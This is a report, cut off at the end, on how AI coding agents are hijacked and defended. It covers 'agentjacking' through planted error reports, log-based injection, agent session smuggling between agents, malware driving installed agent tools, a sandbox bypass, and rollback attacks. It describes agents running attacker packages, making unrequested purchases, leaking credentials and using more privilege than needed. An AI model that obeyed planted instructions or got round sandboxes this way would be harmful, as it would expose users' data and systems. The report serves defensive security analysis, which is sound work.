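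Whether the companies consented affects both the ethics of the test and the strength of its evidence. A company that has agreed to a test may ask its agent about the planted error straight away, perhaps on a machine set up for it. If no company agreed, Tenet ran its code on other people's computers without permission, however little the code did, but the successes would be better evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

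Propelex also attributes the failures to agents that happened to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command, which it dismisses as "a configuration coincidence, not a prompt-injection defense". But if this explanation is right, the confirmation prompt was the only thing that reliably stopped the attack, and the 85% measures how people had set up their agents as much as how easily the models were fooled.

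Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. Tech Jack Solutions classed the 85% and 2,388 figures as self-reported and found no second source confirming them. Its notice also warned of "active exploitation" through 21 June, a claim that no other account supports. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* said it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique.

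Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Sentry experiment. The best independent evidence for the underlying weakness comes from Fendley and colleagues, whose tool identified 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack by posting ordinary content such as a comment. GitHub, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that paid them bounties for the findings. The findings involve only 15 widely used GitHub Actions, though, so fixing one could protect many workflows at once. The study shows that outsiders' text can take over agents in many real configurations, but it can't confirm Tenet's 85% figure.

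### Sentry's reply

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it and switched on a filter that blocked one string used in Tenet's test reports. According to Callahan, the filter was on by 12 June. Sentry declined to make a deeper change, calling the problem "technically not defensible" at the point where reports arrive, and suggested that protection belonged in software around the model.

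Tenet objected that the filter blocks one wording of the attack but not the method. Tenet is right, since an attacker can use different words. But Sentry also has a point, because the key must be public for browsers to report errors, and genuine reports contain all sorts of odd text, including code and user input. A filter strict enough to stop every planted instruction would also discard reports that developers need.

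Sentry's argument is weaker for its MCP server, which it also controls. The server could show which fields came from outside and remove formatting that imitates Sentry's own headings. An agent might still follow a planted instruction, but the attacker would lose the disguise that Tenet's attack relied on. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* notes that Sentry says the server is designed for coding agents with a human in the loop. This assumes that someone examines each command before it runs, which doesn't happen when the user has given standing approval.

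Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, doesn't put all the blame on Sentry. He told TechSpective that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session after the data leaves its servers, and that a model company such as Anthropic can't know each customer's business well enough to judge every action. He compared this to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had settled who was responsible for what.

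Callahan points out that the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier companies use to track known flaws and their patches. Scanners therefore have no vulnerability to report, and companies have to find the risky connections themselves. Sternberg suggests mapping where agents operate and starting with the tools that bring in data from outside.

### A new class of attack?

CPO Magazine agrees with Tenet that agentjacking is new and expects it to become its own threat category. It argues that developers have less room to adjust an agent's guardrails against agentjacking than against more direct prompt injection. Sternberg told TechSpective that the planted text in his attack looks like a routine diagnostic step, not the order to forget its instructions that people imagine an attacker giving the agent. By his account, the agent treats the suggested fix as the conclusion of its own investigation,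 so it doesn't apply a warning about outside data. This is a plausible guess about the model's behaviour, but TechSpective describes no experiment that tests it.

The attack still fits the definition of indirect prompt injection exactly. Other attacks also disguise their instructions as helpful content. In one of Fendley and colleagues' attacks, on a different system, the hostile text posed as a harmless bug report that asked for diagnostic information. SC Media used the older term for Tenet's follow-up work in *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, and Tenet conceded in its own announcement that "the innovation is not a novel exploit".

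Tenet found an unusually good way to deliver the text. Anyone can write to thousands of Sentry projects with keys that the owners publish, and the text then appears in a tool that developers regard as internal. That justifies a warning about error trackers, but the attack is a form of indirect prompt injection rather than a new class, and the same defences apply.

Tenet's August research, called Ghostjacking, shows how widely the method applies. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a web request, it records parts of the request in a log, so an attacker can plant text there by sending a request that gets blocked. In the demonstration, an agent asked to review the blocked requests found a fake security problem and tried to fix it by changing the records that direct the company's web and email traffic so that they pointed to the attacker. SC Media reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code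 running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model.

The estimates of exposure again measure different things. Infosecurity Magazine reported that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable, and that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, another affected service. Callahan puts the share of the Fortune 1000 exposed through Cloudflare's MCP connection at about 27%. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. A company can use Cloudflare without giving an agent permission to rewrite its traffic records, so the 48 organisations are a better guide to who could suffer this attack, though Tenet may have missed others.

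### When the hostile text comes from another agent

If the agent ignores a planted error report, the attacker has to plant another and wait. An attacker who controls a second agent that the victim's agent is already talking to can react to what the victim's agent does and try again immediately.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this agent session smuggling. Its demonstrations used the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets agents run by different organisations delegate tasks to one another. A2A lets two agents exchange many messages while both keep track of the conversation. The victim's agent first sends a genuine request. Before answering, the malicious agent sends requests of its own, and the victim's agent responds to them as part of the same job. The malicious agent then returns the expected answer, and the user sees a finished task.

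Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could look up a customer's portfolio and buy shares, and connected it to a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, as if it needed the answers to do the research. Through these questions it obtained the earlier conversation with the user, the financial assistant's instructions and a full description of the financial assistant's tools. In the second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for.

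The user would normally have noticed neither, because an ordinary chat window would have shown only the market news. The extra messages appeared in the researchers' developer interface and in the activity log.

A malicious agent can do more over several turns than in a single message. It can find out which tools the victim agent has before trying to misuse them. Unit 42's first demonstration extracted this kind of information, and its second assumed that the attacker already knew about the share-buying tool. The attacker can also split a suspicious request into questions that each look reasonable, so a filter that examines one message at a time may find nothing wrong. If the victim agent refuses, the malicious agent can rephrase the request or offer a reason. Each answer the victim agent gives becomes part of its context and can make the next request look like a natural continuation. Unit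 42 cites earlier research showing that attacks spread over several turns are harder to defend against.

Unit 42 contrasts this with MCP, whose servers it describes as generally keeping no memory of a session and using no AI model. This is true of many servers, but the protocol doesn't require it, so a hostile MCP server can keep records of earlier calls and have a language model write its replies. The attacker gets another turn only when the agent calls the server again, which makes the attack slower and less certain than over A2A, where long conversations are normal.

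The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and says it has not seen the attack used outside of demonstrations. The attacker must first get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. To prevent this, Unit 42 recommends that agents present cryptographically signed descriptions of their identity and capabilities, but it acknowledges that a signature can't stop a trusted agent from being subverted.

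Tenet found an example of that problem in Sentry's own AI agent, Seer. When a coding agent asked Sentry about an error, Seer read the fake report and passed on the attacker's fix as its own finding. The coding agent then ran it. A signature verifying Seer's identity would not have prevented this, because the message really did come from Seer.

Unit 42 also suggests comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the conversation if it strays too far. This should catch a share purchase in the middle of a news briefing, but it may miss a question about the customer's investments, which a research assistant could plausibly ask in order to choose relevant news. Unit 42 does not report how well any of its recommendations worked.

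### Separating data from instructions

The easiest defence is to tell the model which text to distrust. Tenet tried this with detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data, and agents still ran its package. But the published accounts don't compare the attack's success rate with and without the instructions, so the warnings may have stopped some attempts. CPO Magazine's statement that agents "always" obeyed the planted text contradicts an 85% success rate.

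Fendley and colleagues describe an attack on Google's official GitHub Action for its Gemini coding agent. The action placed outsiders' comments in a separate section of the prompt, with a warning that the section was untrusted, but the researchers still got the agent to reveal credentials. Google acknowledged the flaw and fixed it.

Published success rates for defences can also mislead, because developers often test their defences only against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The defences included warnings in the prompt, special training and separate filters. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A filter that stops known attacks is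 still worth having, but its success rate is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who can study it and keep trying.

A stronger approach is to prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests one such design, CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call. Hostile text can still supply a false value, but it can't add a step to the program, and a rule can stop the agent from sending a private file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

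CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents under attack, with a guarantee that its security rules held. The same kind of agent without the protection completed 84%. The difference is modest, but AgentDojo tasks are mostly office work such as email, banking and travel, where the steps are often clear from the request. A developer who asks an agent to fix whatever errors it finds can't say beforehand which steps are needed. An agent built like CaMeL could fetch the Sentry reports and propose a change, but a suitable rule would stop it from installing a package named only in the report. The developer would have to approve the installation or do without it. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether what the agent tells its user is true, so a false report could still lead to a false summary.

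### Restricting tools and isolating execution

If planted instructions get through, limiting the agent to commands that look harmless offers little protection when those commands can reach a secret. The Gemini agent could run only a short list of approved commands, which looked safe because they were for reading and searching files. Fendley and colleagues used only those commands to obtain the credentials, which were in the memory of a running program that the agent could inspect.

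They attribute the leak to three conditions together: an outsider's text entered the prompt, credentials were available while the agent ran, and the agent could read and disclose them. Removing any one of these would have stopped that attack. The credential is often the easiest to remove, since an agent that sorts incoming bug reports may not need one that can change the code.

The Cloudflare attack similarly depended on Tenet's agent being able to both read the firewall's log and change the company's traffic records. With read access alone, the agent could have reported the fake problem but not acted on it. A company could have one agent session review the log and leave any changes to a person or to a separate session that never sees the raw log. But if the first session passes its conclusions to the second as free text, the planted instruction can pass along with them, as it did through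 Seer.

Isolation limits the damage by running the agent's commands where they can't reach the rest of the computer or the network. CPO Magazine reports that in Tenet's tests, sandboxing did not stop agents from following the planted instructions. A sandbox was unlikely to stop them, because it doesn't change what the model reads or how it responds. But it can keep a command from finding credentials or sending them anywhere.

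Tenet's free hardening tool for Cursor and Claude Code, agent-jackstop, works largely on this principle. It blocks outbound connections except to approved addresses, stops the agent's commands from reading credential files, and asks a person to approve every command. It also tells the agent to treat tool output as untrusted. According to Tenet, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, denying outbound access by default "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak". The reasoning is sound for the Sentry attack, which had to fetch a package from the public registry and then contact Tenet's server. However, neither SC Media nor Callahan reports a test of the attack with the tool enabled.

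A network block can also miss attacks that go through services the agent is allowed to reach. Many developers will approve the public package registry because they need to install packages, and Tenet had put its package there. Fendley and colleagues' attack sent the stolen credential out in a comment on GitHub, which a coding agent is likely to need. In the Cloudflare attack, the harmful change went through the connection that the company had set up for its agent, so there was no unfamiliar address to block.

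The isolation can also fail. Tenet found that Claude Desktop's network sandbox would accept an access token hidden in a document the agent was reading. The attacker could use their own copy of the software to obtain a token with generous permissions. When the victim asked Claude to analyse the document, the agent used the attacker's token to get data past the sandbox's network controls. The token was genuine, but the gateway that controlled outbound traffic did not check that it belonged to the victim's environment. Anthropic patched the flaw before Tenet presented it in August.

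## What does a hijacked session inherit?

An intruder who gets into an agent session can use whatever the session already holds. On a developer's laptop this is often a lot, because the harness normally runs under the developer's own account and can open most of the files she can. Some of what the session holds works only while the intruder controls the agent, but the intruder can copy the rest and keep using it after the session ends.

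### From environment secrets to subordinate agents

Many programs get their passwords and keys from environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. A harness launched from a terminal receives the terminal's variables and, unless it filters them, passes them to every command the agent runs. Other secrets, such as repository tokens, are often stored in files in the user's home directory, and most are bearer tokens.

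Programs often get cloud access by taking on a role, which is a set of permissions. The cloud provider issues temporary credentials for the role, typically valid for an hour or a few hours. Stolen copies stop working when the credentials expire, but an intruder who stays in the session can request new ones, just as the agent would.

If the agent can operate a browser in which the user is logged in to websites, the intruder can act on those sites through the agent without seeing the cookies. If the agent can also read the browser's files, the intruder may be able to copy the cookies and use them elsewhere. The intruder can also send requests through the agent's tool connections. They may be able to copy a tool's credential if the harness keeps it on the laptop, but not if a remote service keeps it.

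A standing approval only stops the session's harness from asking the user for permission, so it is useless on another machine. In the live session, it lets the intruder use everything else in the session without alerting the user. An intruder who can change the settings, as the stolen OpenClaw token's scopes allowed, can also add new approvals.

Many agents have a memory, which consists of notes saved for later sessions. An intruder can read these notes, but adding to them may be more useful, because a planted note can influence sessions that start after the user has replaced every stolen credential. Many harnesses also let an agent start subagents to handle parts of a task. These subagents usually receive some of the first agent's tools and permissions, and they treat its instructions as legitimate.

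| What the session holds | Usable only through the live session? | Can an intruder copy it out? | Does it outlast the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment secrets | No | Yes | Yes, until someone replaces them |
| Repository token | No, if it is a bearer token | Yes | Yes, until expiry or revocation |
| Cloud role | Only the ability to request new credentials | Yes, the current credentials | Copied credentials do, usually for a few hours at most |
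| Signed-in browser session | Yes, if the cookies are out of reach | Yes, if the agent can read the cookies | Yes, until logout or expiry |
| Tool connection | Yes, if a remote service keeps the credential | Yes, if the credential is on the machine | The saved login usually does |
| Standing approval | Yes | No | Yes, if the harness saved it |
| Memory | No, since later sessions load it too | The text, yes | Yes |
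| Subordinate agents | Mostly | No | Sometimes, if they run in the background |

If the repository token is sender-constrained and the matching key is stored where the agent can't read it, such as in a security chip, a stolen copy of the token is useless. But the intruder can still use the token through the agent, which is allowed to use the key.

### Drift: tokens that worked without the agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. Companies connected Drift to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. These connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user in another without knowing the user's password. The company approves the connection once, and Drift keeps a token for it.

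In August 2025 a thief used these tokens to take data from Drift's customers. The security firm Mandiant dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June the thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections.

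*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thief then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon cloud keys. If an employee had once pasted a password into a support case, the thief could use it to get into another system.

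On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens. Salesloft at first indicated that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

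The exact number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some of these may have lost nothing. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). That figure is a minimum, since a company can be a victim without announcing it.

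The Drift case was credential theft rather than agentjacking, because the thief could use the tokens without hijacking the chat agent. But a hijacked agent can leak the same kind of token.

The limits on each token reduced the damage. The email tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same company. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected a service with an API key, a long-lived secret that they managed themselves, had to revoke the key at that service.

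### Nx: malware that used the agents it found

Nx is a tool JavaScript developers use to build and test software. At about 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025, attackers began publishing malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Kurmi (2025) reported for the security company StepSecurity that these versions stayed available for just over five hours.

*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that Nx normally gets 4.6 million downloads a week. That is roughly 140,000 in five hours, but many of those would have been for older, clean versions, so it isn't an estimate of infections. Kurmi estimated that thousands of developers may have been exposed.

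The malware looked for access tokens, server login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what it found to public GitHub repositories. If the developer had the command-line agents Claude, Gemini or Q installed, the malware used them to help search the machine and steal data. Kurmi called this the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way, while Gooding and colleagues called it one of the first.

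The malware was already running with the developer's privileges, so it could probably have opened the same files without an agent. But an agent can search from a description, so the malware's author doesn't have to predict every file name. The developer had already installed the agent and logged in. An intruder can therefore inherit an idle agent even when there is no running session to take over.

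The stolen credentials remained useful after the malicious packages were removed. Researchers at the security firm Wiz later saw someone, perhaps a different attacker, apparently using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

The attackers could publish as Nx because they had stolen its npm publishing token. According to Nx's postmortem, they got the token through a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows.

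### Why build pipelines are exposed

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test, package and publish software when somebody changes the code. These jobs need powerful credentials, such as the token for publishing a new version. On a public project, anyone can start some of these jobs by proposing a change.

The attack on the faulty Nx workflow involved no AI. The team had added the workflow on 21 August to check the titles of proposed changes, and the project's advisory, quoted by the software security company Socket, describes two mistakes in it. The workflow inserted the title into a command in a way that let part of the title run as code. It also used a setting that runs the job with the project's permissions, including a token that could write to the repository, instead of those of the person proposing the change. A stranger could therefore run code with the project's permissions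 by proposing a change with a specially written title.

Putting an agent in a pipeline can create the same problem even if the workflow handles an outsider's text correctly, since the agent may follow instructions in that text. Fendley and colleagues consider attackers who want to steal credentials, read or change protected data, or send requests to connected services. In some workflows, a maintainer has to read the outsider's comment before starting the agent. The outsider can get around this check by hiding text that the web page doesn't display but the agent still reads, or by changing the comment after the maintainer has read it.

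Pipelines also tend to run without anyone approving each step. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes attacks by Elad Meged of Novee Security on pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the vendors' default or recommended configurations. In one pattern, secrets leaked through two decisions that were each reasonable alone. The harness approved a command because it only read data, then posted the output publicly by default.

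Anthropic fixed each leak and paid Meged for it, but he kept finding new ones. Google's advisory gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Meged found that Google's agent did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured. With OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a pipeline could leave files that the next stage trusted. An operator should therefore check where an agent's output goes and whether a later stage with more authority will act on it.

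Pipelines are easier to protect than laptops in one respect, because the operator knows what each job is for before it starts and can give it a credential for that job alone. An agent on a laptop might get any request, so developers tend to give it all their own credentials.

### Account authority and task authority

Account authority is everything an account is allowed to do. Task authority is the part the agent needs to do what the user asked. The supercomputing agent that opened project B's files while working on project A had the account authority but not the task authority. A repository service can check whether a token allows a change to the code, but it normally has no record that the user asked only for a correction to the delivery dates.

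The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the authority it needs for its job. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that even the choice between two tools can matter. A tool that edits one record and a tool that edits the whole database may both complete a task, but an intruder can do far more with the second.

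Task authority is hard to define because people rarely state it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes the obvious junk and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old settings file containing the only copy of the company's production credentials. Both agents have done what the user literally asked, and no attacker is involved. Software outside the agent can enforce limits on its task authority only if someone has written them down.

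Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested how much difference a written boundary makes. He gave five small language models 128 office-style scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with hostile instructions in the material they read. He recorded the action each model chose, then sent the identical request to the service with different credentials. One was a broad bearer token, and the others allowed only the actions and resources he had listed for the task. Because the request stayed the same, any difference in the result had to come from the credential, not the model's behaviour.

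The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times, in about a third of the valid trials. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of these requests, and the rest failed for other reasons. With the task-limited credentials, it carried out none, although the models had been fooled just as often. As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, this is expected, because a service that correctly enforces a list of permitted actions will refuse any other. The experiment shows that a company can limit the harm from a fooled model without making the model harder to fool.

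The list also has to describe the task well enough. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the limits allowed both because each was a permitted action on a permitted account.

### The high-performance-computing benchmark

On a supercomputer, an agent with a user's full account can commit thousands of hours of machine time with one command. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) presents the HPC Agent Security Benchmark for this setting. It includes 12 attacks on the system that supervises running jobs, three scenarios with real agents, and a check of the gate that controls which jobs agents may launch. Each test specifies the attack and the outcome a secure system must produce, so other developers can run it on their own systems.

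In the agent scenarios, 16 agents each had to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid at a different temperature. Each agent needed to launch one program, LAMMPS, as a single process. The policy allowed only that program, with at most one process per launch. Every launch had to pass through the gate, which was ordinary software with no language model. The gate compared the command with the policy and refused any launch it couldn't fully interpret.

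Two of the agents found a planted notice in the site's notes that ordered them to start one job with 64 processes and another that would archive the user's home directory. Two more had the same orders added to their task instructions, to simulate an attacker who already controlled those instructions. In the last of three full runs, both agents with altered instructions tried to obey, as did one of the two that read the notice. One agent tried the archive job again after the gate refused it.

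Across those three runs and two more, the agents attempted 24 of the planted launches. The gate refused all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because both planted orders were far outside the policy, and a limit of one process will always exclude 64. The second is more useful because it shows that a tight rule need not obstruct the work. But every agent had almost the same job, so one short policy suited them all. A research group whose members run many different programs would find such a policy harder to write.

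An attacker could also stay within the policy, for instance by having an agent run LAMMPS at the wrong temperature. The agents made this kind of mistake even without an attack. In one run, 12 of the 16 used the program's default settings instead of their own. Even in the best run, only five reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own logs. All the wrong results came from permitted launches. Metere therefore recommends that a site set the inputs itself for important calculations, run the job under an account the agent can't use, and recompute the results from the program's own output.

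The rest of the benchmark tests whether control continues after a launch. Each supervised process holds a lease, a short-lived permission that four coordinating programs keep renewing, and the process pauses if the lease runs out. When Metere shut down two of the coordinators, all 16 agents and their running simulations paused about eight seconds later. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted. An earlier version sent stop signals to the agents but not to the simulations they launched, which would have left part of a hijacked session running.

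The system also withstood all 12 infrastructure attacks, after Metere fixed the faults that earlier tests exposed. His company makes the system, and he ran the tests on a single computer. The agents all used the same small model, with 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would obey the planted orders. But the gate's decisions don't depend on the model, so it would have refused the same 64-process launch from a stronger one.

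### One bug fix with three permissions

In the earlier example, a developer's agent is correcting the delivery dates in her company's web shop. Suppose her repository token never expires and can read and change all 40 of the company's repositories. Her cloud role can read customer orders and update the live site. The "always allow" rule she approved for the tests covers every command that starts with the name of the project's package tool.

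An intruder takes over the session through text in the bug ticket. The package tool can download and run other programs, so the "always allow" rule lets the intruder run code without an approval prompt. That code can use the cloud role to copy the customer orders and alter the live site. It can use the repository token to copy the source code of all 40 projects and change any that don't require a review. It can also send the token to the intruder, who can keep using it until somebody revokes it.

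Suppose the company replaces the token with one that works only for the shop's repository, can propose changes but not merge them, and expires that evening. The intruder loses access to the other 39 repositories and has only a few hours to use a stolen copy. But the customer orders and the live site are as exposed as before.

The next step is to narrow the cloud role. To correct the dates, the agent might need the shop's recent error logs, but it doesn't need customer orders or permission to update the site. If the role can only read logs from the test version of the shop, the intruder can't update the site, and can't see customer orders unless someone has copied real customer data into those logs.

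The "always allow" rule is the hardest to narrow. Even if it covers only the test command, an intruder can have the agent put hostile code in a test and then run it, because tests are code and the agent must be able to edit the project's code to fix the bug. To prevent this, approval binding would have to cover the contents of the test files as well as the command. A simpler solution is to run the tests in a container that has no network connection, no credentials and no files from outside the project.

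The container also protects the other two changes. If tests run directly on the laptop, hostile code can search the developer's home directory, where the old token or a wider cloud credential may still be. If it finds either, giving the agent a narrow credential achieves little. The harness's file-reading tools need the same limits on what they can read, because they run outside the test container.

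After all this, the intruder can still sabotage the fix. The agent could propose a change that corrects the dates but also sends customers' addresses to a stranger once the company installs it. Limiting the agent's permissions won't prevent this, because its task is to change that code, so the person who reviews the change has to notice the sabotage.

### What least privilege costs

A company has to set an agent's permissions before it knows everything the task will require. If the bug turns out to be in a shared library in another repository, the developer's agent will have to stop and ask. An agent that often has to stop saves less time, so its user may give it broad permissions again.

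Hagverdiyev cites results from PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the user's request. It authorised 71 of 100 ordinary tasks without asking the user. When the tasks were worded more precisely, it authorised all 100. Vague requests therefore cause many of the permission prompts, and users can reduce the number by saying more at the start. PAuth also prompted the user for permission on all 634 hostile actions in the test, but a prompt stops an attack only if the user refuses.

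In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the limited credentials blocked no legitimate requests. This is close to a best case, because he wrote the permissions for each task by hand. After a refusal, the models took a safe next step in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but he did not check whether they finished the task correctly.

Other kinds of protection can interfere more with authorised tasks. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) measured how often OpenClaw completed such tasks with and without four defences. In one category of tasks, the defences lowered its success rate from 98.7% to between 84.7% and 94.0%. In another, a prompt-based defence lowered it from 93.3% to 68.0%, while another defence, ResGate, left it at 94.7%, which is not clearly different from the rate with no defence. The loss of usefulness therefore depends heavily on the defence and the kind of task.

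The evidence suggests that a company can't leave powerful tools available and rely on the agent to choose the weakest one that will do the job, especially after a hijacking. *FORTIS* (2026) tested agents under ordinary conditions, with no attacker, and concluded that using more privilege than necessary is a structural tendency of current frontier models. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studied the same behaviour in eleven models. Its human reviewers removed any case in which the weaker tools couldn't do the job, so necessity couldn't explain a model's choice of a stronger tool.

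Banning agents avoids the problem but also gives up their benefits. Metere reports that at least one university computing centre forbids agents to submit or manage jobs unless a person explicitly approves each action. Narrow permissions are a better choice for routine work with predictable needs. For open-ended work, a company can start by removing permissions no task is likely to need, such as a bug-fixing agent's access to customer orders, and let the agent request others as needed. It can also test a policy before enforcing it. Metere's gate can record what it would have refused without blocking anything, so the operator can see which legitimate jobs a new limit would stop.

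## What can go wrong when a saved session is resumed, and do signed checkpoints prevent it?

When a harness resumes an agent session from a saved copy, the agent can regain permissions that the company withdrew after the copy was made. The agent may also repeat a payment, or release files it never checked because its saved history records a check of a different version. These problems can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause them by tampering with the saved copy or making the agent fail at the right moment.

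### What a checkpoint saves

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and sorted their checkpoints by what each one restores.

Some checkpoints save only the state of the framework, the software library used to build the agent. That state includes the conversation, intermediate results and the remaining steps, but not the files the agent has been editing. LangGraph, a widely used framework, saves a checkpoint after every step and by default sets no limit on how many it keeps. CrewAI, another framework, normally saves one after each completed task.

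Coding agents more often save the project's files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, can copy the project before it changes a file, but skips files larger than 10 MB. When the user restores an earlier copy, Hermes brings back the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline takes a snapshot after it edits files or runs a terminal command. The user can then restore the files, the task history or both, so they could combine this afternoon's conversation with this morning's files.

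The broadest checkpoints save a whole machine. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments, can record the file system and memory, including running programs. The memory is likely to contain working credentials, so a company should encrypt these snapshots as well as protect them from tampering.

Even a whole-machine checkpoint can't restore outside systems such as a bank or a mail server. If a user restores an agent at four o'clock to its state at two, a payment made at three has still gone through. A permission that a manager withdrew at half past three is still withdrawn, but the agent's restored notes show it as valid.

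### Altered checkpoints and old ones

An attacker who can write to the harness's checkpoint storage could edit a checkpoint, for instance to add a standing approval or fake user messages. The harness can detect the edit if it has a reliable way to check that the checkpoint matches what it saved.

The attacker could instead replace the newest checkpoint with a genuine older one. The older checkpoint is unaltered, so a test for tampering finds nothing. To detect the swap, the harness has to track which checkpoint is the latest.

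An attacker may be able to trigger a rollback without access to the storage. Harnesses routinely restore old checkpoints after a crash or when a user wants to undo something, so an attacker who controls a service the agent relies on may only need to send a well-timed error message.

### Action Replay and Authority Resurrection

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that use a legitimate rollback. In Action Replay, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent pays, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, the agent pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

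The standard protection against accidental repeat payments is a unique reference that the program attaches to each request. If the same reference arrives twice, the payment service returns the first result without paying again. This works for ordinary programs because they can send an identical request after a restart. A language model writes the request again, and the new version may differ, because rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the output even at the model's most predictable setting. In the example, the agent generates a new reference, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

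Zheng and colleagues tested this with the Claude Code harness, an open model named Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and ten trials without a restore produced none. This comparison is not very informative, because an agent that has just paid and hasn't crashed has no reason to pay again. The more useful finding is that the bank's check missed all ten duplicates. It might have caught them if the harness had created the reference from something that stays the same across a restore, such as the approval number.

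Authority Resurrection involves a dishonest employee. A customer, Alice, asks a company to delete her data, and a manager issues a single-use approval token. The employee's agent uses the token to delete the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data with the same token.

The attack worked in both attempts when the approval service checked only the token's signature. When the service also kept a list of used tokens, it refused every reuse. Even with only two attempts, chance plays little part in this result, because a service that keeps no record of use cannot recognise a used token. Approval binding would also have helped, since a token valid only for Alice's data would not have worked on Bob's, though it might still have allowed a second deletion of Alice's.

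Repeated actions are a common complaint. Zheng and colleagues found reports of them for all 12 frameworks and tools they surveyed, including emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. These are mostly bug reports, with no attacker involved. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks and found that their documentation isn't reliable. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run does not repeat completed work, but in Khan's tests it did. LangGraph also repeated a completed task after a crash, although it had saved the result.

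Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new tool call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the session. It would also warn the agent before it tried to reuse a spent credential.

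Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled. The risk of it being fooled is serious because an attacker may have written part of the text being compared, such as the description on an invoice. A fixed rule that compares the recipient, amount and approval number would be harder to fool, but somebody would have to write one for each tool.

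Khan proves that no software can correctly handle both an accidental repeat and a deliberate second attempt if nothing in the request to resume distinguishes them, because the two identical requests need opposite responses. This supports ACRFence's requirement for an explicit new branch. ACRFence would treat an equivalent call as a repeat. For payments this is the better mistake, since someone who wants to pay the same amount twice can say so.

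### Execution continuity

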